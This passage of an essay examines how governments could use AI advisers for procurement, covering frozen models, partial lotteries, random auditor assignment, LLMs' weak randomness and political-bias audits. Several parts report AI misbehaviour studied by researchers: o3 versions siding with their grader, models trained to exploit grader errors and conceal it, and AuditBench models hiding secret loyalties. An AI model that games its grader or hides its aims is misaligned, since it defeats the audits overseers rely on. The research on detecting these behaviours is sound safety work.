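The officials must also not look for the hidden answer elsewhere. If they rephrase the question or ask a second adviser, the first adviser's reward is based on a world in which people have read a forecast much like its own. Rubi and Johannes point out in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* that several counterfactual oracles can bring back self-fulfilling predictions even if each one works as intended. Hiding one ministry's forecast of semiconductor prices changes little if another ministry has published a similar one.

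Rewarding the right thing also does not guarantee that a model will aim at it. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* lists this among the problems the design leaves unsolved. Training can produce unintended aims, as it did in the later versions of o3 that sided with their grader. The design deals only with the adviser's own incentives, so a contractor who edits the prompt can steer a counterfactual oracle as easily as any other model.

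Learning from hidden cases conflicts with keeping the model fixed. The ministry can do both by saving the scores, training the next version on them, and committing to that version before the next round of tenders.

### What freezing and publishing cost

A frozen adviser goes out of date. It may not know that firm C lost its best engineers in March or that parliament changed the security rules in April. The ministry can add new facts to the prompt, but whoever selects those facts can steer the adviser.

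The threshold model gives a rough idea of when freezing an adviser is worthwhile. Suppose an up-to-date adviser is right 80% of the time when honest and 20% when captured, while a frozen one that nobody can capture is right 75% of the time. If the probability of capture is c, the up-to-date adviser is right with probability 0.8 − 0.6c, so the frozen one does better when c is above about 8%. If the frozen adviser's accuracy has fallen to 65%, it does better only when c is above 25%. The ministry should therefore replace the frozen adviser on dates announced in advance, often enough to keep the loss of accuracy small.

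Emergencies are harder to plan for. Suppose someone discovers during a tender that the adviser reads prices in thousands of euros as prices in euros. Correcting the prompt would help everyone, but whoever can change the prompt can also steer the advice. Kroll and colleagues describe the same pressure in American elections, where officials have replaced certified voting software with uncertified updates to fix bugs or add functions. The ministry could cancel the tender and start again, but a person who has seen the recommendation could claim to have found an error whenever firm C loses, just as a bidder who loses a draw could claim that its computer crashed. The ministry should therefore test the adviser on invented bids before the deadline, and leave any later decision to cancel to people who haven't seen the result.

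Publishing criteria encourages people to game them. Kroll and colleagues note that if taxpayers learn which entries on a return make an audit likely, evaders will change those entries, and the entries will stop being informative. The damage depends on how easily people can change what the criteria measure. A firm can easily add the phrase "proven record of reliability" to its bid, but it would struggle to invent ten completed contracts that the ministry can check.

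A commitment lets the ministry publish the criteria and their weights while keeping the model and the exact prompt secret until submissions close. Firms then know what the ministry values but can't test their bids on the real adviser, unless they guess which model it is or somebody leaks the prompt. The drawback is that outsiders can't object to the prompt's wording beforehand. The prompt also becomes public after the first tender, so the ministry would need a new one each time, and every new prompt is another opportunity to favour someone.

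Even if every step works, a commitment proves only that the adviser did not change. Kroll and colleagues say that procedural regularity does not make a rule good policy. If a developer trained the model to favor firm C, or an official wrote the prompt to favor it, the fingerprints will still match and every replay will recommend C. The ministry therefore has to test for bias before it commits, because the procedure will then preserve any bias along with the rest of the adviser.

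## Combining AI advice with real lotteries

An adviser that nobody can change repeats its errors in every tender. Even a good adviser's scores may look more precise than they are. The ministry can rely on the scores where they separate the bids clearly and draw lots where they don't. It can also draw lots to choose which adviser to consult, or which cases an official should decide afresh.

### Five bids and an error of three points

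Suppose the adviser gives firm A 81 points, B 80, C 79, D 62 and E 50, and each score may be off by up to three points. A's true score is then between 78 and 84 and C's is between 76 and 82, so C may well be better than A. D can't be better than A, because its true score is at most 65.

The ministry could hold a partial lottery among the firms that might be the best. A firm enters if its highest possible score is at least 78, the leader's lowest possible score. This makes the cut-off a score of 75, so A, B and C enter, each with a one-in-three chance. If the scores are exactly right, the winner's score will average 80, one point below the leader's 81.

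The draw keeps a small favour from deciding who gets the contract. If the ministry simply hired the top scorer, someone could win the contract for C by adding three points to its score. With the draw, those three points would leave C's chance at one in three. To win outright, C would have to lead by more than six points, which would take a score of 88, nine points above its true score. Someone could instead take six points off B, which would remove B from the draw and raise C's chance to one in two. Getting D into the draw would take 13 extra points and give it only a one-in-four chance.

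People who want to influence the result will therefore concentrate on the cut-off. A sixth firm would have no chance with 74 points and a one-in-four chance with 75. That gives it a reason to cheat, though a weaker one than the single point between A and B creates when the top scorer wins automatically.

The size of the error also affects who gets in. If a friend of D persuades the ministry that scores can be off by ten points, the cut-off falls to 61 and D enters. If a friend of A persuades it that the error is half a point, the cut-off rises to 80 and C drops out. The ministry should settle this figure before it sees any bids.

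It can estimate the error by scoring old bids many times while varying the order and the wording of the question. Some of the variation may come from a model's tendency to output particular numbers. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) proposes measuring this tendency by asking the model for random whole numbers on the scoring scale and recording which ones it gives most often. The one-point gap between B and C could be partly due to a bias towards 80.

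However, repeated scoring detects only inconsistency. If the contractor has told the adviser to add ten points to C, the adviser may do so every time, so that C consistently scores 89 and wins without a draw. A partial lottery protects against steering that is small compared with the error. It makes larger steering easier to notice but doesn't prevent it.

### Claims and uncertainty

*Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) makes the fullest case for adding chance to algorithmic decisions. It focuses on fairness more than capture and gives two arguments.

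One approach relies on the philosopher John Broome's idea of a claim. A person has a claim to something if fairness requires that she get it. Suppose two patients have waited equally long for a kidney and are otherwise alike in relevant ways. Giving the kidney directly to one overrides the other's claim, whereas a lottery gives both a chance, which Broome calls a "surrogate satisfaction". He thinks this also applies when claims are slightly unequal, because it would be odd if equal claims deserved equal chances but a slightly weaker claim deserved none. He therefore favours a weighted lottery, in which stronger claims get better chances.

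The other argument is that predictions are uncertain, and always choosing the top scorers ignores that uncertainty. A model may underrate someone because its training data contained few people like her. If an organisation using the model always selects by rank, she loses every time, and if many organisations use similar models, she loses at all of them. Jain and colleagues cite a report that more than 60% of the Fortune 100 companies buy hiring software from the same vendor.

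For the ministry, the argument from uncertainty seems stronger than the argument from claims. A good bidder may have a claim to the contract, since Jain and colleagues count merit as a basis for claims. But the ministry is buying maintenance for the public's benefit, and a firm that misses out on a contract is not in the same position as a patient who misses out on a kidney transplant.

In the simplest weighted lottery, each firm's chance is its score divided by the sum of all five scores. The scores add up to 352, so A's chance is 81/352, or 23%, while D has 18% and E has 14%. This lottery is very hard to steer, since three extra points raise C's chance only from 22.4% to 23.1%. But the ministry would hire D or E, the two clearly weaker firms, almost a third of the time.

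The philosopher Brad Hooker raised this kind of objection to Broome. Jain and colleagues illustrate it with two patients, one with a 99% chance of survival and one with a 1% chance. A weighted lottery could give the treatment to the second, which seems very unfair to the first. They therefore also propose a partial lottery, in which the strongest candidates get places directly and people near the cut-off draw lots for the rest.

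They tested this on Swiss data about 78,294 unemployed people, with enough places to help a quarter of them. The aim was to choose those who would otherwise be out of work for at least a year. With 1,000 people and 250 places, the 125 with the highest predicted risk would get places outright, and the next 250 would draw lots for the other 125. When places went strictly by rank, about 63.3% of the people chosen would have been out of work that long. The partial lottery lowered this by about 0.8 percentage points, or two people in 250.

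The lottery reduced accuracy so little partly because the predictions were already poor. Jain and colleagues argue that a lottery may sometimes only appear to reduce accuracy. In simulations with known claims, lotteries lost more accuracy when places were scarcer, but half-and-half lotteries like this one still lost less than five percentage points.

They also measured how many people are rejected by every decision-maker. In one simulation, a partial lottery that lowered accuracy by 2% reduced this group by more than 20% when there were at least three decision-makers.

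"Lotteries and AI Advisers in Public Decisions" doesn't recommend lotteries for every decision. A criminal court, for example, has to establish whether each defendant is guilty, and defendants aren't competing for a limited number of acquittals.

### What research funders have found

Research funders have tried partial lotteries on real applicants. Fang and Casadevall (2016), in *Research Funding*, proposed that reviewers select the best proposals and funders then choose among them by lottery, because review panels can't rank good proposals accurately. The Research on Research Institute in London has recorded more than ten funders that use or have tested some form of lottery, with 11 new cases since 2022, according to 冯 (2026), in *基金申请书难分高下，多国采用“抽签”打破评审僵局*.

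Australian data show how much research funding depends on luck even without a lottery. *Using lotteries to increase fairness and efficiency in research assessment* (Barnett, 2025) reports that 9% of proposals would have won funding whichever reviewers they got, 61% never would have, and 29% would have won with some reviewers but not others. A lottery for the 29% would replace the luck of who reviews a proposal, which people can try to influence, with a draw that nobody can lobby.

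The Swiss National Science Foundation uses a rule much like the one for the five bidders. Its statisticians treat each proposal's rank as a range instead of a single position. If the range crosses the funding line, the proposal falls into a grey zone, and the panel may draw lots among the proposals there. It may also fund none of them (虎嗅网, *为什么越来越多科研基金，开始用抽签决定谁拿经费？*, 2026). This option makes the process more vulnerable to capture, because the panel can see who is in the grey zone before it decides whether to hold a draw.

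The British Academy, which funds humanities and social science, holds a wider draw for its small grants. Its fellows check each application against a quality threshold, about 60% pass, and a lottery picks the winners from those. In the 2025–26 round, it made 244 awards from more than 1,200 applications. If the usual share passed, each application in the draw had roughly a one-in-three chance, however far above the threshold it was.

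The number of applicants rose by about 70% after the lottery began in 2022, according to the British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025). Researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage rose from 13% of applicants to 19%, and from 11% of award holders to 17%. Their share of awards was a little below their share of applicants both before and after, so the lottery seems to have helped mainly by leading more of them to apply, rather than by removing bias among the assessors. The Academy extended the trial to 2028 partly because it didn't yet have enough data on the research itself.

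A German foundation drew lots before anyone judged the proposals. In 2024 it received 6,033 short expressions of interest, drew 500 and invited those applicants to write full proposals. It received 461 and funded 152. *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* (Luebber, Krach and colleagues, 2025) estimates that this process cost applicants, reviewers and staff €4.2 million in working time, compared with €13.1 million if everyone who wanted to write a full proposal had done so. The share of women among the winners rose from 38% in 2022 to about 47% in the two lottery years. But in 2022 the foundation had taken applications first-come, first-served, so the increase doesn't show that a lottery does better than ordinary review.

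A draw before the evaluation would do the ministry more harm than good. Reading bids with an AI adviser takes few resources, so the draw would mostly save the bidders' time. If the ministry drew three of the five firms and evaluated only those, it would have a 40% chance of excluding the best firm without reading its bid.

These studies also leave the question of capture mostly open, because the funders were trying to reduce bias and workload, not bribery. One of the funders, the Austrian Science Fund, removes names from applications to its 1000 Ideas programme before its board screens them, as Vingre describes in *Funding high-risk research*. The ministry could likewise remove names from the bids, although a list of past contracts would often identify the firm.

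### Drawing the adviser by lot

An official who can choose her adviser can choose one that recommends firm C. Suppliers may make their advisers agreeable so that officials come back. The Indian state of Gujarat had this problem with human auditors, and regulators and economists tested a remedy there.

Industrial plants in Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The plants chose and paid the auditors, so an auditor with a reputation for leniency got more work. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so at least some auditors were presumably skipping measurements.

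The experiment covered 473 plants over two years, 2009 and 2010. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe how they put about half of the plants, chosen at random, under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not change it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
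- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the percentage but not which plants the engineers would visit.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. Auditors whose readings were closest to the engineers' got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate got 35,000.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne dust and soot particles, but the engineers found that 59% exceeded it. Across all the pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new rules cut such false reports by about 80%. The plants also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants improved most.

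Some auditors worked for plants in both groups at the same time, and they reported higher pollution at plants under the new rules. The same people reported more honestly when the plant didn't choose or pay them and someone might check their work, so the improvement didn't come just from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't tell how much the random assignment contributed. They think the parts depend on each other. A plant could bribe even a randomly assigned auditor if nobody checked the readings, and checks would do less if auditors still needed a lenient reputation to get hired. Gujarat adopted the reforms in 2015, and according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, software now assigns the auditors so that neither they nor the regulators have any say. India's 2025 rules on environmental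 audits also require random assignment, according to the legal information site TaxTMI.

The ministry could copy much of this. It could approve five AI advisers, pay their suppliers from a central budget, and use a public draw to pick one for each tender after the bids are in. The official could no longer pick her favourite, and a supplier would gain nothing by pleasing her. Firm C couldn't tailor its bid to one model, though it could still try to write a bid that all five would rate highly.

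The draw would reduce the profit from capture without eliminating it. In the earlier example, a group of firms paid €400,000 to capture an adviser that handled 1,000 cases worth €20,000 each to them. If a draw divides the cases among five advisers, capturing one gives the firms about 200 cases, or €4 million. They still get back ten times what they spent, compared with 50 times before. The ministry would need 50 separate advisers for the firms to only break even, and far fewer companies than that train leading models.

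Three of the five products may run on the same underlying model, with different names and system prompts. That model would then have three tickets in the draw, just as people whose names appeared twice on the Atlantic City jury list had two, and anyone who captured it could steer the advice in 60% of the cases. The ministry should therefore give each underlying model one ticket, however many suppliers sell it.

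Models from different companies may still share errors because they learned from much of the same text. If all five overrate polished prose, firm C can win with polished prose whichever model the draw picks. This is the biggest difference from Gujarat, where auditors knew how to measure pollution but had a reason not to, so better incentives solved much of the problem. Changing who pays the supplier won't fix a model that misjudges a bid because of its training.

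Jain and colleagues tested a related method in which they trained 11 versions of a model, each on a random half of the data. People ranked in the top quarter by all 11 versions got places outright, and the rest entered a lottery weighted by how many versions had ranked them that high. With one type of model, this put 32% of the places into the lottery but lowered accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, compared with 0.6 for a draw of the same size near the cut-off.

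For a single contract, this method gives each firm the same chance as picking one adviser at random and following it, much like the random ballot among evaluators. But consulting all five advisers lets the ministry see whether they agree. Agreement is reassuring only if the advisers don't share a mistake, and Jain and colleagues' 11 versions all learned from one dataset.

### Having people redo a random share of the cases

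The engineers' repeat visits in Gujarat suggest another use of chance. The ministry could let the adviser recommend a winner for every contract, then pick 20% of the contracts at random for officials to decide again from scratch, and the officials' choice would stand.

Several details from Gujarat seem worth keeping. The engineers came from institutions that never audited those plants, so they had no clients to protect. At the ministry, the officials should come from another department and not see the recommendation. As with the hidden forecasts, the draw should happen only after the adviser's answer is in the log. If the draw also picks the officials, a bidder won't know whom to approach.

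Judging bids differs from measuring smoke because honest people often disagree about which bid is best. A 2018 study supported the Swiss foundation's doubts about ranking. In it, 43 reviewers scored the same 25 American grant applications and hardly agreed at all. One case of an official picking A after the adviser picked C therefore proves little, so the ministry has to look at how often the two disagree and in which cases.

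Suppose officials disagree with honest advice 30% of the time and with steered advice 70% of the time, and someone steers the advice on 30 of the 40 largest contracts out of 1,000. If the ministry draws 200 contracts with equal chances, it should expect about 62 disagreements, compared with 60 if nobody had steered the advice, which is too small a difference to notice.

The ministry could instead redo half of the 40 large contracts and 180 of the others, which is the same amount of work. With steering, it should expect about 12 disagreements among the 20 large ones, instead of six. Without steering, 12 or more would happen only about once in 200 times. It therefore makes sense to give large contracts a higher chance of a second decision and to count their disagreements separately.

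Redoing half of the large contracts also halves what anyone steering the AI can gain from them. Bidders could capture the officials too, but they would then have to pay to influence both the officials and the AI. The officials must also decide without help from the same AI model.

### Why the model can't run the draw

Language models are bad at picking at random, even when they can explain what randomness requires. This makes an AI adviser poorly suited to running the draw itself, although it would be convenient to have it score the bids, identify three that are too close to separate, and pick one of them.

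Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, asked three Gemini models to guard four computer servers. On each of 1,024 separate occasions, a model chose one server to inspect. The models were told that an attacker was watching for patterns and that every server should have an equal chance of being inspected. Against truly random inspections, the attacker would succeed 75% of the time. An attacker who had learned the models' habits would succeed between 96.6% and 99.9% of the time, because each model had one server that it almost never inspected.

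The same weakness would undermine the random second decisions if the adviser chose which contracts to send to the officials. A bidder could learn which kinds of contract the adviser rarely picked and steer the advice only on those.

The habits are easy to influence as well as to predict. When Gu and colleagues asked a model to choose evenly from the list "left, right, up, down, fire", it seemed to prefer "up". When they moved "up" and "down" to the front of the list, it tended to choose "left" and "right". An official who noticed a similar pattern could help firm C by reordering the names.

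Changing the temperature didn't solve the problem. One model, told to answer without reasoning first, chose 42 every time it had to pick a number from 1 to 100. Early versions of the models, before the training that turns them into assistants, came much closer to equal chances, so the later training may make the problem worse.

The language of the request matters too. Coronado-Blázquez (2025), in *Deterministic or probabilistic?*, found that models asked for random numbers often gave predictable answers, which varied by model and language. In the coin tosses in *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), several models gave nearly equal numbers of heads and tails in one language but strongly favoured one side in another. Most of the models did much better at inventing four-digit PINs, and came close to giving every number an equal chance.

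A model that produced perfectly fair coin flips would still not give the ministry a lottery, because people could edit the prompt or ask again. Gu and colleagues found that strong models can turn a random number supplied from outside into a properly random choice, so the adviser could use a number from a public beacon. But a few lines of software can do the same arithmetic more reliably, and the bidders can check it by hand.

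### What a draw discards and what it tells the losers

The obvious objection to drawing lots between close scores is that it wastes information. A score of 81 is still slightly better evidence of quality than a score of 79, even if each may be wrong by three points. 虎嗅网 reports a more specific complaint from critics of grant lotteries. They argue that a research project's value depends partly on how it fits with existing methods and open questions, so a draw leaves out something experts can consider.

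This is a good argument against wide draws like the British Academy's, where an outstanding proposal has no better chance than an adequate one. It is weaker against a draw among A, B and C, where the experts or the adviser have already assessed the options and the expected loss is one point. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on the stakes. It probably is for a maintenance contract, but if each point meant another patient's life, the ministry should choose A unless it had strong reason to suspect steering.

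A draw can also produce information. New Zealand's Health Research Council has drawn lots among shortlisted researchers since 2013. In *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, Barnett, Blakely and colleagues used these draws to compare the later output of winners and losers, as in a medical trial. They followed 88 researchers for an average of 3.8 years. The ministry could also learn from its draws. If it always hires the top scorer, it never finds out how firms with slightly lower scores would have done. After enough draws, it can check whether firms that scored 81 do better work than firms that scored 79, and narrow or widen the draw accordingly.

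The other objection is that a draw gives the losers no reason for their loss. A firm that spent weeks on its bid may want a better explanation than that its number wasn't drawn. Many of the German applicants seem to have felt this way. Half of them preferred the lottery overall, mainly because it meant less work, but only 35% favoured it on fairness. However, the British Academy's chief executive said in *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (Times Higher Education, 2025) that rejected applicants had become more accepting.

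With a partial lottery, the ministry can still give reasons to the firms it screens out. It can tell D that it scored 62 when it needed 75, and show it where it lost the points. It can't give firm B a reason like that, because nothing in B's bid explains why it lost to A. But the ministry wouldn't have had a good reason to give B under a strict ranking either, because B would have lost by one point, which is less than the error in the scores.

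Spiekermann (2021), in *Good reasons for losers*, argues that a proper lottery does give losers a reason, namely that they could easily have won. This has to be true, and equal odds on paper don't guarantee it. He imagines two 50-year-olds competing for something that only one can have. Someone decides between them by looking up the numbers they drew as students in a lottery for university places. Nobody remembers the numbers, so each seems to have an even chance. But a lower number would have sent the loser to a different city, where he would have made other friends and led another life. Telling him that he could easily have won is unconvincing, because if he had won, he would have been a very different person.

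A toss of a fair coin passes this test, since a slightly different flick of the thumb would have reversed the result. So does a draw that uses a future number from a beacon. A language model asked to pick at random may fail the test. If it nearly always chooses the first firm on an alphabetical list, firm C could have won only by having a different name.

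## What audits of an AI adviser's neutrality can show

The ministry has to test its adviser for bias before committing to it, because a frozen adviser keeps whatever bias it has. The ministry therefore needs to know how an unbiased adviser would behave. Most of the research concerns political questions, where people disagree about what counts as unbiased even more than they do with bids.

### What neutrality could mean

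Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that no AI system can be fully neutral. A moderate answer is still a political position, and declining to take a position tends to help whichever side is already stronger. Checking an answer for neutrality is also hard, because its consequences are uncertain and nobody can be sure of its author's intentions. There are also technical obstacles, because people choose the training text and rate the answers, and the software picks words partly at random, so a model that is neutral on average can still be biased in a particular answer.

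They think developers can still approximate neutrality, and describe eight ways to do so. A model can refuse to answer, give related facts without answering, present every reasonable view, or label its own bias. Each of these has drawbacks. For example, if someone asks how much of a budget should go to schools, a model that replies only that schools now get 30% may seem to endorse that figure. Three more ways concern a system's behaviour across many answers, and the last is a market of many systems with different biases.

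Only one of the eight, "uniform neutrality", directly limits steering. A system has it if

M(x | K) ≈ M(x | L),

where M is the system's answer, x is the question, and K and L are two sets of facts about the person asking. The model that gave two German politicians' offices opposite verdicts on AI regulation seems to have failed this test, although the two e-mails also voiced different worries. The list also includes the opposite approach, "reflective neutrality", in which a system mirrors each user's own bias. That might suit a voter who wants help expressing her views, but for the ministry it would amount to deliberate sycophancy.

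A Stanford HAI policy brief reports that, in a test of ten models, open-source models showed more political bias overall. This complicates the ministry's choice, because it has good reason to prefer a model that bidders can download and rerun. Newer open models may do better, so the ministry should test the one it plans to use.

In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Stray (2025), a scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in California, proposes a definition that a survey can test. Researchers show an answer to people on each side of a dispute and ask whether it fairly includes their view. The most neutral answer is the one with "maximum equal approval". If 80% of one side and 30% of the other approve of one answer, 55% of each side approve of a second, and 20% of each approve of a third, the second is the most neutral.

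Stray rejects the simpler idea that a neutral AI should leave people's opinions unchanged. Such an AI would have to hide any evidence that favoured one side. An adviser on bids would likewise be useless if it never changed an official's mind.

Stray's definition and most of the eight approximations concern balance, so an adviser could meet them and still be steerable. They also suit procurement poorly, because the ministry wants the best bid, not a summary that all five firms find fair. For the ministry, balance mainly means that swapping the names on two bids shouldn't change which bid wins.

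### Paired-prompt tests

A careful paired-prompt test has four steps:

1. Auditors write two requests that differ only in the side or party concerned. One might ask for an essay defending the Democrats' health policy and the other for an essay defending the Republicans'. For the ministry, the pair would be the same two bids with the names swapped.
2. They give the model each request in a new conversation, so that the first answer can't affect the second.
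3. A grader, either a person or another model, compares the answers using written criteria.
4. The auditors average the results over many pairs. They also run control pairs, in which nothing relevant differs, to see how much answers vary anyway.

*Poli-Bias* (2026) shows why controls are useful. It gave models legally equivalent scenarios involving different countries. Two Qwen models scored about the same as the other models on the control pairs, but much worse when the countries differed. They rejected the scenario's premise for only one of the two countries in 22.3% and 14.2% of pairs, compared with at most 2.8% for the other models. Without the controls, the auditors might have thought the two Qwen models were merely erratic.

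Developers published large tests of their own models in late 2025. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two answers in each pair were similar in depth, engagement and evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

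Anthropic's model was therefore grading itself and its competitors. It put two of the competitors slightly ahead, which is mildly reassuring. As a check, Anthropic had GPT-5 grade a sample, and the two graders agreed 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. But two models can agree because they make the same mistakes. They can also apply the criteria differently. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* shows that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful but did not do what the request asked.

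The score also depends on the instructions the model is given. Anthropic tested its models with its own app's system prompt, which asks for balance. Companies that build products on Claude can give it different instructions, so the 95% doesn't apply to the adviser the ministry's contractor builds. The same is true of the newer scores in Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), which are 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6.

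OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions per topic that range from angry liberal to angry conservative. GPT-5 graded each answer separately for five kinds of bias, such as stating political opinions as its own or covering only one side. On a scale from 0 (no bias) to 1, the worst older model scored 0.138, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Angry liberal questions shifted the answers most.

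OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show any sign of political bias. Most ChatGPT responses presumably have nothing to do with politics, so the figure is weak evidence about bias in the ones that do.

### Outside tests disagree

Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), mostly at the Center for AI Safety, look for subtler bias in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*. In one example, GPT-5.5 gave a ten-point critique of Christianity when asked to attack it, but declined to attack Islam in a similar way and offered a more careful critique. They score models on sentiment consistency, which measures whether a model uses the same tone and framing for both sides, and helpfulness consistency, which measures whether it carries out each request. A model that hedges about everything can score well on the first and badly on the second. When the researchers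 gave Claude models Anthropic's instructions on even-handedness, sentiment consistency rose and helpfulness consistency fell by about the same amount.

The *Washington Post* asked six models political questions in 2026 and checked whether each answer gave arguments from the left, the right or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that 80% of GPT-5.5's answers gave only left-leaning arguments. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93% of its answers.

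Four models appear in both studies. The even-handedness scores below come from Phan and colleagues' rerun of Anthropic's requests, and the last column comes from the *Post*.

| Model | Even-handedness | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency | Only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 40.5% | 72.8% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 38.0% | 76.3% | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82% | 33.2% | 78.8% | 70% |
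| Grok 4.3 | 53% | 25.2% | 71.5% | 40% |

Gemini and GPT-5.5 are nearly tied on even-handedness and far apart on the *Post*'s measure. Grok 4.3 comes last on the first three measures but second on the fourth. A supplier could therefore truthfully advertise whichever result it preferred.

*Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, attributes much of the *Post*'s result to its set-up. The *Post* had told the models to write at most 30 words, at a ninth-grade level. With the same instructions, the LessWrong analysis got similar results for GPT-5.5. The share of left-only answers fell to 62% without the word limit and to 34% with no system prompt. It fell further, to 15.8%, after the analysis dropped questions on which few people in one of the parties held the position assigned to it, such as whether the United States should conquer territory for resources.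 For Claude Opus 4.8, the same changes reduced the share from 38% to zero.

This doesn't show that GPT-5.5 is neutral, because under stricter grading 72.6% of its answers to the remaining questions still showed some preference for the left. A commenter objected that a model could mention both sides every time and still always choose the left-wing policy. The ministry should worry about this too, because an adviser could describe all five bids fairly and still recommend firm C every time.

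Averages can also hide steering on a single subject. The Decoder notes that Grok gave left-only answers more often than right-only ones in the *Post*'s test, but gave only right-leaning arguments on transgender rights, in line with Elon Musk's public position. This one example could have an innocent explanation, but someone who steered an adviser on a single kind of contract would produce the same pattern.

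People made the judgements in some tests. The *Post* assigned its own labels, and the LessWrong author's AI grader agreed with 178 of the 180. Harrison (2025) describes a Stanford study in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning bias in models' answers on contentious topics, so the ratings come from both sides, as Stray's definition requires. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports on a test of four chatbots with more than 3,100 questions. Biased answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left, and those from Grok mostly leaned right. The results of these tests fairly consistently indicate that most models lean left, but they differ on how much.

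### Comparing models with the public

Frazier and Reddie (2026) describe a different test in *The Government Is Choosing AI Models. Who Chooses Their Values?* They propose that governments prefer models that reason as the public does. A committee of experts and members of the public would write hypothetical cases and keep them secret. A panel drawn by lot would study the facts and competing arguments for each case, then give a decision and its reasons. The models would get the same material, and the committee would score how closely their decisions and reasons matched the panel's.

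Unlike a paired-prompt test, a test that scores a model's similarity to the public could show that the model treats both sides alike but overlooks something most people care about. However, it rewards similarity even when the public is wrong, as Frazier and Reddie acknowledge. If contracts depended on the score, developers would train their models to match public opinion instead of to reason well. On abortion or guns, there is no single public view to match, so Frazier and Reddie would test whether a model can represent each side fairly, which is close to Stray's position.

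On technical subjects, the panel would depend on the committee's account of the facts. Bagg's juries would face the same problem if one person wrote their briefing. If the committee favoured large firms, the panel might too, and then the model with the best score would also favour them.

A panel could help decide how much weight to give price, reliability and local jobs when comparing the five bidders, but it would be much less useful for judging whether firm C can maintain a computer system.

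### How many tests are enough

Suppose two bids are equally good and the adviser picks firm A 55% of the time. Over 1,000 such contracts, A would win about 550, or 50 more than its fair share. To detect this, auditors might accept a 5% chance of wrongly accusing a balanced adviser and want an 80% chance of catching a tilted one. The number of pairs they need is about

((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / 0.05)² ≈ 780.

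The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate, the 0.84 from the 80% chance of success, and the 0.05 is the distance between 55% and an even split. Because the formula squares that distance, small tilts take many more pairs to detect, about 19,600 for a 51–49 tilt. With 30 pairs, the auditors could reliably detect only a tilt of about 75–25 or larger.

The pairs also have to be independent. Anthropic's 1,350 pairs seem more than sufficient, but they cover 150 topics, with an average of nine pairs each. If a model leans left in an essay on gun control, it may well lean left in a story about it too. Suppose results on the same topic have a correlation of 0.25. The 1,350 pairs then carry about as much information as

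1,350 / (1 + 8 × 0.25) = 450

independent ones. New topics are therefore worth more than new wordings of old ones.

Rare tilts are harder still. If an adviser misbehaves in one case in 10,000, the chance that it does so at least once in 1,000 random checks is

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%.

If 1 in 10,000 cases is bad, the auditors need about 30,000 random checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one. If n random checks find nothing, the auditors can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/n. After a thousand clean checks, that limit is about three bad cases per thousand.

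These figures hold only if auditors can recognise a bad answer. If the adviser recommends C's bid over an equally good one from A, the answer looks ordinary. The auditors would have to swap the bidders' names and repeat the test to see anything wrong.

Auditors can save a lot of work by testing the decisions where steering would be profitable. In the earlier example, the firms steered 30 of the 40 largest contracts and none of the other 960. A random sample of 20 from all 1,000 contracts would have about a 46% chance of including a steered one, while a random sample of two from the largest 40 would have about a 94% chance.

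### Looking for concealed aims

Paired-prompt tests look for a particular kind of bias. Auditors may also want to know whether a model has an aim that its supplier hasn't disclosed or doesn't know about. In 2025 Samuel Marks and his colleagues designed a game in which auditors looked for such an aim. They trained a model to exploit errors in the kind of automatic grader developers use in training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams of people then investigated the model, as Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) recount in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. Because the researchers knew what the model had been trained to do, they could use the game to compare auditing methods.

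But a single model is a narrow test. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for *AuditBench*. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation, and was trained to be less likely to disclose it. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With ordinary chat, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, in which a second model wrote many varied openings for the tested model to continue, raised this to 58%.

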